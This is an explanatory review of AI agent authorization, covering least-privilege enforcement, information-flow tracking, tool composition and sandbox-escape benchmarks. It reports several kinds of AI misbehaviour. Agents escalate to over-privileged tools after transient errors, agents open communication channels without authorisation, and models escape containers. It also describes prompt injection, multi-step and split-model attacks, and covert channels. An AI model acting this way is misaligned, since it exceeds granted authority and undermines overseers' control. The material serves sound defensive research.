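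Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes two Microsoft permissions that are each sufficient and minimal, although neither covers everything the other allows. Microsoft rates both at the same privilege level, so a developer needs some other reason to choose between them.

### Five levels of permission for one request

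Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one code repository. A repository stores a project's files and their history, and its issues are the bug reports and suggestions people post there. If the user connects the assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can access. The summary needs two read-only tools in one repository.

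**Visible tools.** The developer can show the model only the two reading tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats every visible tool as a temporary grant of authority. In the paper's example, an agent summarising an email doesn't need to see tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. If it sees them, only the model's own judgement stops a malicious email from triggering them.

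**Calls at each step.** The assistant needs tools to list and open the issues, but it needs neither once it is writing the summary. Software can therefore check each call against the current stage of the task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and argues that the default settings of common agent frameworks confuse showing a tool with authorising every use of it. All three limit the available tools by default, but the paper proposes also checking each call.

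A tool that reads issues takes the repository's name as an argument. If it accepts any name, the assistant can also read issues in the user's private projects. A rule can restrict the argument to the repository in the request.

**Returned data.** Anyone can post an issue on a public repository, so the returned text may contain instructions meant to hijack the assistant, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In one reported case, text in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A filter can return only the fields the summary needs, and the system can record that the assistant has read untrusted text. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose keeping that record for the whole session and using it to restrict later actions, because the text stays in context after the agent's permission to read has expired.

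**Inheritance by sub-agents.** The assistant may divide a long list of issues among several helper agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which predicts the permissions needed for the whole task before the system reads any repository text. Each helper can receive only permissions included in that prediction. A helper that summarises ten issues would get read access to them and could not gain write access that the task never had.

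A token limited to reading this one repository would have prevented the reported attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code. A workable system therefore has to set new limits for each task.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Telling an agent to use few privileges only suppresses unwanted actions, so researchers have put checks in the software between the model and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a written policy. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and may set conditions on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

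A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, then a proposed policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent checks this condition with a solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly. The system automatically applies changes that only narrow the agent's permissions and requires approval for any others. A malicious email may therefore mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent new permissions without approval.

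Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack agents doing banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. They report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates needed a decision. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

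These benchmarks test whether an outsider can redirect an agent, but they don't test agents that look for their own way around a block. When Progent blocks a call, the agent by default gets a message suggesting that it "try other tools or arguments". That is sensible advice for an honest task, but it makes it more important that every permitted call is safe.

MiniScope bases its limits on OAuth, a common standard that lets people connect one service to another without sharing their password. OAuth groups operations into scopes, such as reading mail or managing mail. MiniScope treats a scope that supports more tools as broader and more sensitive. It calculates the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan requires and asks the user to approve any that are missing. It then forwards the permitted calls, using credentials that the agent never receives.

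Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions. By their measure, proprietary models achieved 70 to 83% of the optimum and open models 20 to 34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. MiniScope cannot prevent misuse within a scope that the user has approved.

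AgenTRIM restricts the tools that an agent can see at each step, as Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, describe it. Iyer and Babu give exact rules for a similar filter. Let *s* be the facts established so far, *R* the facts a tool needs in order to run, and α the authorisations it requires. A risky tool becomes visible only if it lies on a minimal path to the goal and

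*R* ⊆ *s* and α ⊆ *s*

For example, the filter hides the tool for sending email from the agent until the system has confirmed the recipient. On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the filter stopped all planted instructions from triggering the high-risk tools they targeted, and agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation. The defence failed when an attack could forge the confirmation.

### Computing permissions from the task

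Noyan tested a system that calculates an agent's permissions before it starts work. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The agent's department must be entitled to it, a small language model must predict that the task needs it, and the resulting combination of permissions must not break company policy. The dataset contained 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions. Each permission was weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, and the weights totalled 31 points.

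Department limits alone removed 27.9% of this weighted exposure compared with granting every permission. Adding the task prediction raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 4.8 of the 31 points. At the recommended setting, the predictor's unnecessary grants averaged only 0.53 points per task, so most of the remaining exposure came from permissions the tasks needed.

However, 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they required, so they would fail or need someone to step in. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, wrongly restricted 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same thresholds. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for deployment that included wrongly restricting fewer than 10% of tasks, and no setting of either model met it. The 84.4% figure also counts wrongly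 removed permissions as successes, so it means little without the figure for blocked tasks.

The policy rules added no measurable benefit while the predictor was working. When Noyan bypassed the predictor, the rules reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6% but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Making the predictor stricter would not solve the problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both omitted permissions that a task needed and granted others that it didn't. A stricter predictor grants fewer unnecessary permissions but omits more necessary ones.

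### What agents do with spare privilege

ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that Yang, Bu and colleagues released in 2026, tests whether agents use more authority than a task requires. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent six tools, any one of which can complete the task. Three are standard, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager could use the normal personnel system or skip the checks by writing directly to the database.

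The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools always work on the first call. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa write that 6 of the 11 agents in the original study chose a stronger tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases.

Tool failures account for much of this behaviour. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the scenarios on eight models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When the standard tools failed once, it used a stronger one before trying all the standard ones in 56.6%. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. An agent that can't complete a step with its ordinary permissions may therefore use any stronger permission it has.

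The October experiment also tested whether it helps to show agents how much privilege each tool carries. The researchers added a note to every tool's description, giving its class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared these notes with an instruction to follow least privilege, and with the two combined. The table shows six of the eight models. Premature escalation means using a stronger tool before trying all three standard ones. Safe completion means finishing the task without using a stronger tool.

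| Model | Premature escalation, no help (%) | Privilege shown (%) | Instruction (%) | Both (%) | Safe completion, no help → both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 11.8 → 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 → 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 → 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 → 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 → 65.8 |
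| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 → 20.0 |

Notes showing each tool's privilege level reduced premature escalation on every model where it was common. Notes of the same length about response times did not, so the content of the notes mattered. But the privilege notes often only delayed the use of a stronger tool. On Qwen3.5-397B, premature escalation fell by 19.3 percentage points, while escalation after trying all the standard tools rose by 15.1. These later escalations were also unnecessary, because every standard tool would have worked on a second call. Combining the notes with the instruction produced more safe completions, probably because the instruction was to retry at the same privilege level.

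Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a stronger tool. It usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which is safe but left most tasks unfinished. The experiment used simulated tools and ran each condition once, and the privilege costs perfectly separated standard from stronger tools in every scenario. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers drafted their privilege labels with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model than the Claude they tested. They regard the notes as a low-overhead supplement to enforcement, because an agent can still ignore them.

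### Can a clever agent misuse a credential that nobody issued?

The best argument for least privilege is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Noyan points out that this holds however well the agent reasons or evades oversight. Unlike monitoring, withholding a credential works without anyone having to recognise misuse, whatever form it takes. The argument for withholding credentials is also stronger than the one for removing knowledge, because general intelligence helps an agent deduce a missing fact but gives almost no help in guessing a random key. Zhu and colleagues treat the chance of a correct guess as negligible.

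This argument depends on the software enforcing the limits correctly. Iyer and Babu's filter protects nothing if the server still accepts calls to hidden tools. MiniScope relies on each service's tools doing what their specifications say. One version of Progent works as a proxy, a program that calls to outside tools pass through, and it can't check tools built into the agent. Several organisations usually share enforcement, and a mistake by any of them can leave a gap. Under the guidance from the Singapore meeting, agent developers should check tool access, the companies that deploy agents should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers should isolate the machines.

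The agent must also have no other route to the same result. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider this the most demanding assumption in their own proposal. Let *I* be the authority that the credential issuer has granted and *E* everything the agent can actually bring about. The issuer can limit and measure *I*, but the guarantee needs

*E* ⊆ *I*

A tool server with its own broad credentials, an old token saved in a file, or another program that acts for the agent can break this condition. A nightly job that publishes drafts, as in the website example, can also break it. Several permitted tools may together produce a forbidden result, and an agent that escapes its sandbox may find credentials on the host machine.

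The third assumption is that nobody has manipulated the task description. Noyan acknowledges that a poisoned description will make the predictor grant too much. Progent assumes that the user's request is honest, and CapScope reduces the risk by setting permissions before it reads any repository text. But a user can unknowingly paste a malicious passage into the request. A dishonest user may not need a trick, since they can ask for any permission their account allows. Least privilege mainly protects users and their organisation from an agent's mistakes or an outsider's instructions.

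Even when all three assumptions hold, the agent can misuse permissions that its task really needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose limiting how long it can hold them. An agent would start with a small baseline and borrow further permissions from a budget. If *e*(*t*) is the total weight of the extra permissions at time *t*, *b* the starting budget, *r* the refill rate and Δ any additions the owner approves, then over a period *T*

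∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b* + *rT* + Δ

The researchers illustrate the idea with a simulated attack. While an agent is summarising issues, a planted instruction tells it to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. A separate rule blocks publication, and the owner receives one conspicuous request for access to 22 more private repositories. The researchers chose the parameters to make the mechanism visible and have not tested it on real agents. They also note that the budget limits exposure but doesn't necessarily prevent harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend banning irreversible actions outright or requiring separate approval for each use.

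## Permitted tools that combine into a forbidden capability

Least privilege limits each permission an agent holds, but the agent can combine its permissions to do something its developer meant to prevent, even when every individual call passes its checks.

### A private calendar and a public page

Suppose an AI office assistant may read its user's private calendar, which it needs to arrange meetings, and may post to a public web page, which it needs to announce opening hours. Neither permission alone lets it publish the calendar, but with both it can read an appointment and mention it in a post.

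A reachability graph shows the problem. It has a point for each place that can hold data and an arrow wherever a permission lets data move:

private calendar → agent's context → public page

Let *P* be the set of permitted single moves, and *P*⁺ the set of all moves that chains of them make possible. In this case

*P* = {(calendar, context), (context, page)}

*P*⁺ = *P* ∪ {(calendar, page)}

The developer wants to keep (calendar, page) out of *P*⁺. Approving each tool separately only keeps it out of *P*.

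The combinations soon become too numerous for a person to review by hand. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools, and real tasks often take more than three steps. A computer can avoid checking every sequence by starting at the calendar and following the arrows, visiting each point only once. Drawing the arrows correctly is harder, because it requires knowing everything each tool does with the data it receives.

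Some results need several things at once, which a chain of arrows doesn't express well. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, therefore uses rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". As with the deductive closure of a set of facts, the closure cl(*A*) is everything that the rules put within an agent's reach from a starting set *A*. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, then *A* is safe when

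cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. Suppose the only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give the forbidden capability *f*. An agent with either one alone can't reach *f*, but an agent with both can. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and presents the result as a warning to developers who test components separately and then connect them.

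Ordinary tasks often include a step that needs several capabilities at once. Spera found such steps in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections. This figure doesn't measure how often combinations cause harm, since most of these steps were presumably harmless. For example, an agent might need to check both the price and the visa rules before booking a flight.

### Tools that can build other tools

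A calendar tool does a fixed job, so a reviewer can describe its effects. But the effects of a shell, which runs typed commands, or a code interpreter, which runs programs, depend on what the agent writes. If a developer removes an agent's spreadsheet converter but leaves the interpreter, the agent can write a new converter and save it for later. A browser similarly lets the agent use every function of every website where the user is logged in. In the reachability graph, a general-purpose tool adds arrows to everything the account running it can reach.

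An agent with a code interpreter can replace a removed tool much more easily than it can restore removed access, because the code it writes supplies only the procedure. The environment must still supply the data, computing power, network connection and any credentials. For example, the agent can write a working email program, but the program can't send anything if the machine blocks outgoing connections. A program written to query a payroll database likewise can't log in without a password.

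In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five language models as agents with real tools, while a program between the agent and its tools tracked where restricted data could go. Tracking stopped most leaks, but several still occurred when the agent wrote a script to run later or passed data through a shell, where the program couldn't follow it. Among the four models that still leaked, attacks that hid an action in code to be run later succeeded about 5% of the time, and those that used a shell succeeded about 8% of the time.

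### What anyone can decide in advance

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a computer could check in advance that a permission system was safe. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights over that object. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a particular user or program a particular right.

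They proved that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every system. The commands can be chosen so that the table imitates any given computer program, and a right leaks exactly when the program reaches a certain state. A procedure that always predicted leaks correctly would therefore predict whether any given program reaches that state, which is known to be impossible.

The result holds even for systems whose commands can only add rights and never remove them, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. But Harrison and colleagues also found that a procedure can decide safety for some restricted systems, including those in which each command makes only one elementary change to the table. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how much computation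 this case needs. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, another group presented a system in 1976, known as take-grant, for which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. Programs in that system can change rights in just four ways.

Developers can still check some deployments. If an agent has 20 fixed tools and can't create accounts, sub-agents or new permissions, there are only finitely many arrangements to examine. Computing Spera's closure takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of capabilities that a rule requires. The theorem rules out a universal checker for platforms where agents can create objects and pass on rights without limit. Developers of such platforms can restrict what agents may do, or use a cautious checker that rejects every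 system it can't prove safe, including some that are safe.

A proof of safety also covers only what the model represents. The 1976 question concerns changes in rights, but the calendar leak happens without any such change. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who has given authority to whom and another of where information came from and where it can go. Only the second graph shows the calendar leak. If a nightly job copies a drafts folder to the public site and nobody has recorded that link, neither graph shows the leak through that job.

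### The confused deputy

An outsider can turn the office assistant into a confused deputy. Suppose the outsider emails it to ask for a meeting and adds a line telling it to reply with the user's other appointments. The outsider isn't allowed to read the calendar, but the assistant is allowed to both read it and send replies. A system that checks only the assistant's permissions would allow both calls.

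Agents are especially prone to this, and Iyer and Babu call them confused deputies "by construction". An ordinary calendar program follows instructions in its code and treats an email as data, but a language model receives its user's request and the visitor's email as text in the same context and may follow either. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of untrusted text. They therefore argue that a system should check both whether the agent has permission to make a call and whether the text that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger it.

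Hiding unnecessary tools leaves fewer ways to exploit a confused deputy, but an assistant that arranges meetings by email needs both the calendar and the mail tool. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk labels for individual tools miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in a sequence.

### How often harmless-looking steps add up to harm

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 test cases in which a user leads an agent through two to six tool calls. Every call except the last looks harmless by itself. Language models planned the sequences and ran them in simulated workplaces and other settings to confirm that they worked. In one case, the calls together caused the loss of a document's only copy.

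The researchers tested agents based on eight models, including GPT-4.1. The simulated attacker had up to three turns to get the agent to take the final step. On average, it succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. The lowest rate for any model was 77.8%, partly because that model sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task.

These figures overstate the effect of composition. On 390 of the cases, asking for the final result in a single request succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full sequence. So these agents would usually have produced the harmful result without the earlier steps. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew every tool and all the data in the environment. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier steps into the conversation history instead of having the agents take them. A model from the same family as the planner judged whether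 each attack had succeeded.

A smaller experiment with real file and browser tools was closer to what an outsider would face, because the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. On 32 matched tasks, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 35.5% of the time with a tool sequence prepared and tested in advance, and 12.5% of the time when the attacker improvised.

*AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents during long tasks, includes a similar test and lets the attacker rewrite its prompts when progress stalls. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 20 agent applications already in use, which found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of them.

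### Tasks split across several models

A user can also give different parts of a task to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using models that are now old. In one test, each of 300 examples called for a working program with a specified security flaw. The strongest models could write the program but refused to include the flaw. Weaker open models seldom refused but often couldn't write a working program. The researchers therefore gave the difficult, harmless part to a strong model and the easy, forbidden part to a weak one.

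Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 42.7% of the examples. Opus alone never succeeded. Llama alone succeeded in 2.0%, or 3.3% when the task was split and it did both parts, so the improvement came from combining the models rather than from dividing the work. The gain was smaller for some other models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, which went from 25.3% alone to 31.3% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large jump for Llama.

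In this experiment, the strong model did nothing that its developer had forbidden. A developer that tests only its own model would miss the problem, and its permission system cannot control what a user does with the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) applied the same approach to difficult questions. A weak model divided each question into harmless-looking parts, a strong model answered them, and the weak model assembled the answers. The gains were modest for cybersecurity and larger for biology.

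### Permissions spread over several agents

A company may give the calendar permission to one agent and the publishing permission to another. This separation fails if the agents share a folder, because the first can save an appointment there in a note and the second can post the note. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such connections before the agents start work. In his graph, an arrow can run from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* can read, or if they can exchange messages. He treats every message channel as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks can influence the sender through its answers.

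Large companies would have too many arrows to review, so Parisel keeps only those that connect distant or sensitive parts of the organisation. He scores the distance between actions on two different resources as

*d* = *M* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and *M* is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2. Ignoring sensitivity, two resources in different departments score 1/2, and two in different teams of the same department score 1/8. An arrow stays in the graph if the largest distance between the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the company chooses.

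An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since being able to message another agent doesn't give control over it. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company and doesn't measure how often real agents combine their permissions in harmful ways. The graph also includes only the channels the company knows about, and in 2026 some agents opened a channel between themselves without their developer's authorisation.

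### Tracking where data may go

Information-flow control follows data through a system and limits where it can go. Dorothy Denning's classical form gives each piece of data a security class and defines which classes may flow into which. For example, a summary that combines a private document with a public one becomes private.

Jiang and colleagues use a more specific kind of label. In their system, ChainCaps, every piece of data has a budget *B*, the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* produces *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new budget is

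*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool's description allows. Suppose the calendar's budget is {show to user} and the budget for the office's opening hours is {show to user, post publicly}. A text that draws on both has the budget {show to user}, so ChainCaps blocks the assistant from posting it. Each step can keep or remove destinations but can't add any, so no chain of tools restores a destination that the original data lacked. The operator can approve an exception with a signed token that works once, for one particular release.

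ChainCaps can't trace which words in a model's context influenced its next output, so it applies the limits of everything the agent has read to everything it writes afterwards. Once the assistant has opened the calendar, it can't even post the opening hours. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this rule wrongly blocked the agent in 45% of cases. Clearing the record between tasks reduced the rate to 20%.

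The main test had 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones. Each model attempted every task three times with tracking and three times without. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or helped authorise one.

| Model | Attack success, no tracking (%) | Attack success, with tracking (%) | Harmless tasks completed, with tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
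| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 3.6 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 96 |

Without tracking, the models completed every harmless task, so tracking caused at most about 3 failures in 78 runs. But these results depend on accurate descriptions of each tool and data source. In a separate test, ChainCaps stopped every attack when experts wrote the descriptions and 90.9% when they were written with a checklist, and it allowed every harmless task in both cases. With naive descriptions, it stopped only 27.3% of attacks, and agents completed only half the harmless tasks.

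A company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain these descriptions, and careless ones make the system less safe and less useful. Jiang and colleagues also designed the tasks to focus on combinations of tools, so the attack rates don't represent ordinary office use.

### Checking whole plans

A system can also judge each call together with the calls that came before it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) does this by using a logic program to apply written rules about data sources, destinations and earlier calls. Without the rules linking sources to destinations, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed to block forbidden combinations. The logic program took negligible time to run compared with the language models. Writing the rules, adding exceptions for legitimate tasks and checking the decisions were the larger burden.

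Asking the agent to consider the whole conversation is easier to set up but much less reliable. Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call given everything that had happened so far. This reduced the attacker's first-turn success rate from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it had returned to 86.7%. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments worked somewhat better, with a final attack success rate of 78.1%. These instructions only suppress the behaviour, because the agent can still make every call.

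CaMeL, another design, keeps untrusted data separate from the part of the system that controls the agent's actions. This addresses the confused deputy problem, since a visitor's email can't change the agent's plan. Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't address their attack, in which the malicious instructions come from the user, whom CaMeL trusts. They also say that such designs usually require developers to rebuild the agent. For destructive actions, they recommend asking for confirmation and checking what would change.

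### Banning dangerous combinations

The simplest remedy is to ensure that no agent can read private data and post publicly in the same session. Companies similarly forbid employees to approve their own payment requests. Spera generalizes this idea with minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that lead to a forbidden one but become safe if any one is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include one of these sets.

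Checking whether a combination is a minimal unsafe set is quick. The check computes the closure of the whole set, which must include a forbidden capability, and the closure of each version with one member left out, which must not. Listing every minimal unsafe set can be much slower, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. If the list is manageable, a developer could compute it once and quickly compare each new group of agents with it. The list needs revising whenever someone adds a tool that creates new rules.

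A ban also blocks legitimate tasks that need the whole combination, such as publishing the free slots in a doctor's calendar. Spera doesn't measure how many tasks this would affect. Data tracking can be more selective because it lets an agent hold both permissions and restricts only the data that passes between them. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues list how to limit the combined effects of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

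General-purpose tools are the hardest to fit into any of these schemes, because a rule about named tools can't cover every program an agent might write. Jiang and colleagues suggest having the operating system inspect what a shell does, or monitoring the network for data that their own system can't detect. Both measures operate at the boundary of the machine where the agent runs its code, so they work only if the agent can't get past that boundary.

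## How well capable models escape sandboxes in tests

When an agent can write its own programs, its developer has to rely on the sandbox where they run to contain it. The sandbox's strength depends on how much it shares with the host computer. The best measurements of whether agents can escape are for containers, the type of sandbox many agent developers use by default.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

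The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory and the network, and other programs send it requests to use them. A container is a group of programs that can see only their own files and processes but send their requests to the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs underneath it and divides the real hardware among several virtual machines.

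| Isolation | Shared with the host | Where a flaw could let an agent out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel and hardware | The container's settings, the container software, the kernel |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Hypervisor with few simulated devices, and hardware | The hypervisor, those devices, the hardware |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor with many simulated devices, and hardware | The same places, with more code that could contain a flaw |
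| Any of these without a network | The same as with a network | The same places, but the agent can't contact other machines directly |

A sandboxed program can attack only what it can reach, so each shared component adds code that must be free of exploitable mistakes. MITRE, a research organisation, says kernels typically give attackers more to attack than hypervisors do, so security engineers generally regard containers as the weaker form of isolation. According to course notes from Rutgers University, an attacker who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine is still confined to that machine. Northflank, a hosting company, says the same of lightweight virtual machines that give each workload its own kernel.

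Randal (2019) disputes this ranking in *The Ideal Versus the Real*, which reviews the history of both technologies and challenges the common view that virtual machines offer better security and containers better performance. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, writes in its security manual that current virtualisation technology cannot guarantee separation, and that physical separation is the key element in keeping systems of different classifications apart.

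Developers often run agents in ordinary containers, which provide weaker isolation than lightweight virtual machines or an additional software kernel. Marchand and colleagues write that the largest cloud providers typically use one of these stronger options for the programs they run, while much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own computers use ordinary containers, which are faster and more compatible.

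### The confinement problem

Removing the network doesn't close every path out of a sandbox, since somebody still has to read the agent's results. Lampson (1973) analysed this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asking how a customer who gives private data to someone else's program could stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program might save the data where its owner can read it later. It might use a legitimate channel, for instance by encoding information in the bill that the owner receives. Or it might use a covert channel, a feature of the system that nobody intended for communication. For example, it could vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program could read the pattern from changes in speed.

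A program would be confined if it never called any other program, but Lampson described such total isolation as "quite impractical". Even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry information. He therefore proposed that every program a confined program calls must be either confined too or trusted by the customer. The customer must still trust the supervisor, the part of the system that handles all requests, which in a modern sandbox is the kernel or the hypervisor. Lampson argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

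He also suggested a cheaper remedy, which is to limit how much information covert channels can carry. If a channel carries at most *C* bits a second, then a program running for *t* seconds can leak no more than

leak ≤ *C* × *t*

At one bit a second, leaking a 200-kilobyte document would take about 18 days, but leaking a 128-bit key would take just over two minutes. Such a limit protects large collections of data much better than it protects passwords.

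Lampson was concerned with data leaving a program that itself stays confined. An agent that escapes its sandbox gains direct access to something outside, which is usually worse and is also easier to test for.

### The SandboxEscapeBench tests

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench, a test with 18 tasks. In each task, an agent has a command line inside a container in which the researchers have planted one weakness, and it must read a short text from a file outside the container. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but not what the weakness is. The agent can connect to the host and the internet but has no search tool.

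The container runs inside a virtual machine that holds the target file, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox, which has no known weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues gave models the full solutions to confirm that every task was solvable.

Of the 18 tasks, four concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers at once. Eight concern the software that runs a container, including its settings, and six concern the kernel. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional who knows about container escapes. The easiest tasks should take less than ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours. Two other experts graded the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on the grades of 9 to 11 tasks, and their grades never differed by more than two levels.

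Each model attempted every task five times. In the first round, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer, stronger models with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Token limit | Levels 1–2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 5 (%) | All attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
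| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 93 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

In the first round, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 always escaped at the two easiest levels and succeeded in about 40% of attempts at level 3. Marchand and colleagues write that no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5, although their detailed results include two successes by Opus 4.5 on one level 5 task. They report that Opus 4.5 bypassed the planted weakness on that task and used a different one, which may explain the discrepancy. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of all attempts and the open model gpt-oss-120b in 16%.

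Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had solved 10. Mythos did far better at level 5 than at level 4, so the levels, which estimate difficulty for people, don't predict difficulty for models well. However, there were only ten attempts at level 4, and Mythos's true success rate there could plausibly be between 11% and 60%.

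Results from other tests of Mythos may not be directly comparable. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that evaluators have used two versions, an early one and a much stronger one from April.

### The effect of a larger token budget

In the first round, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

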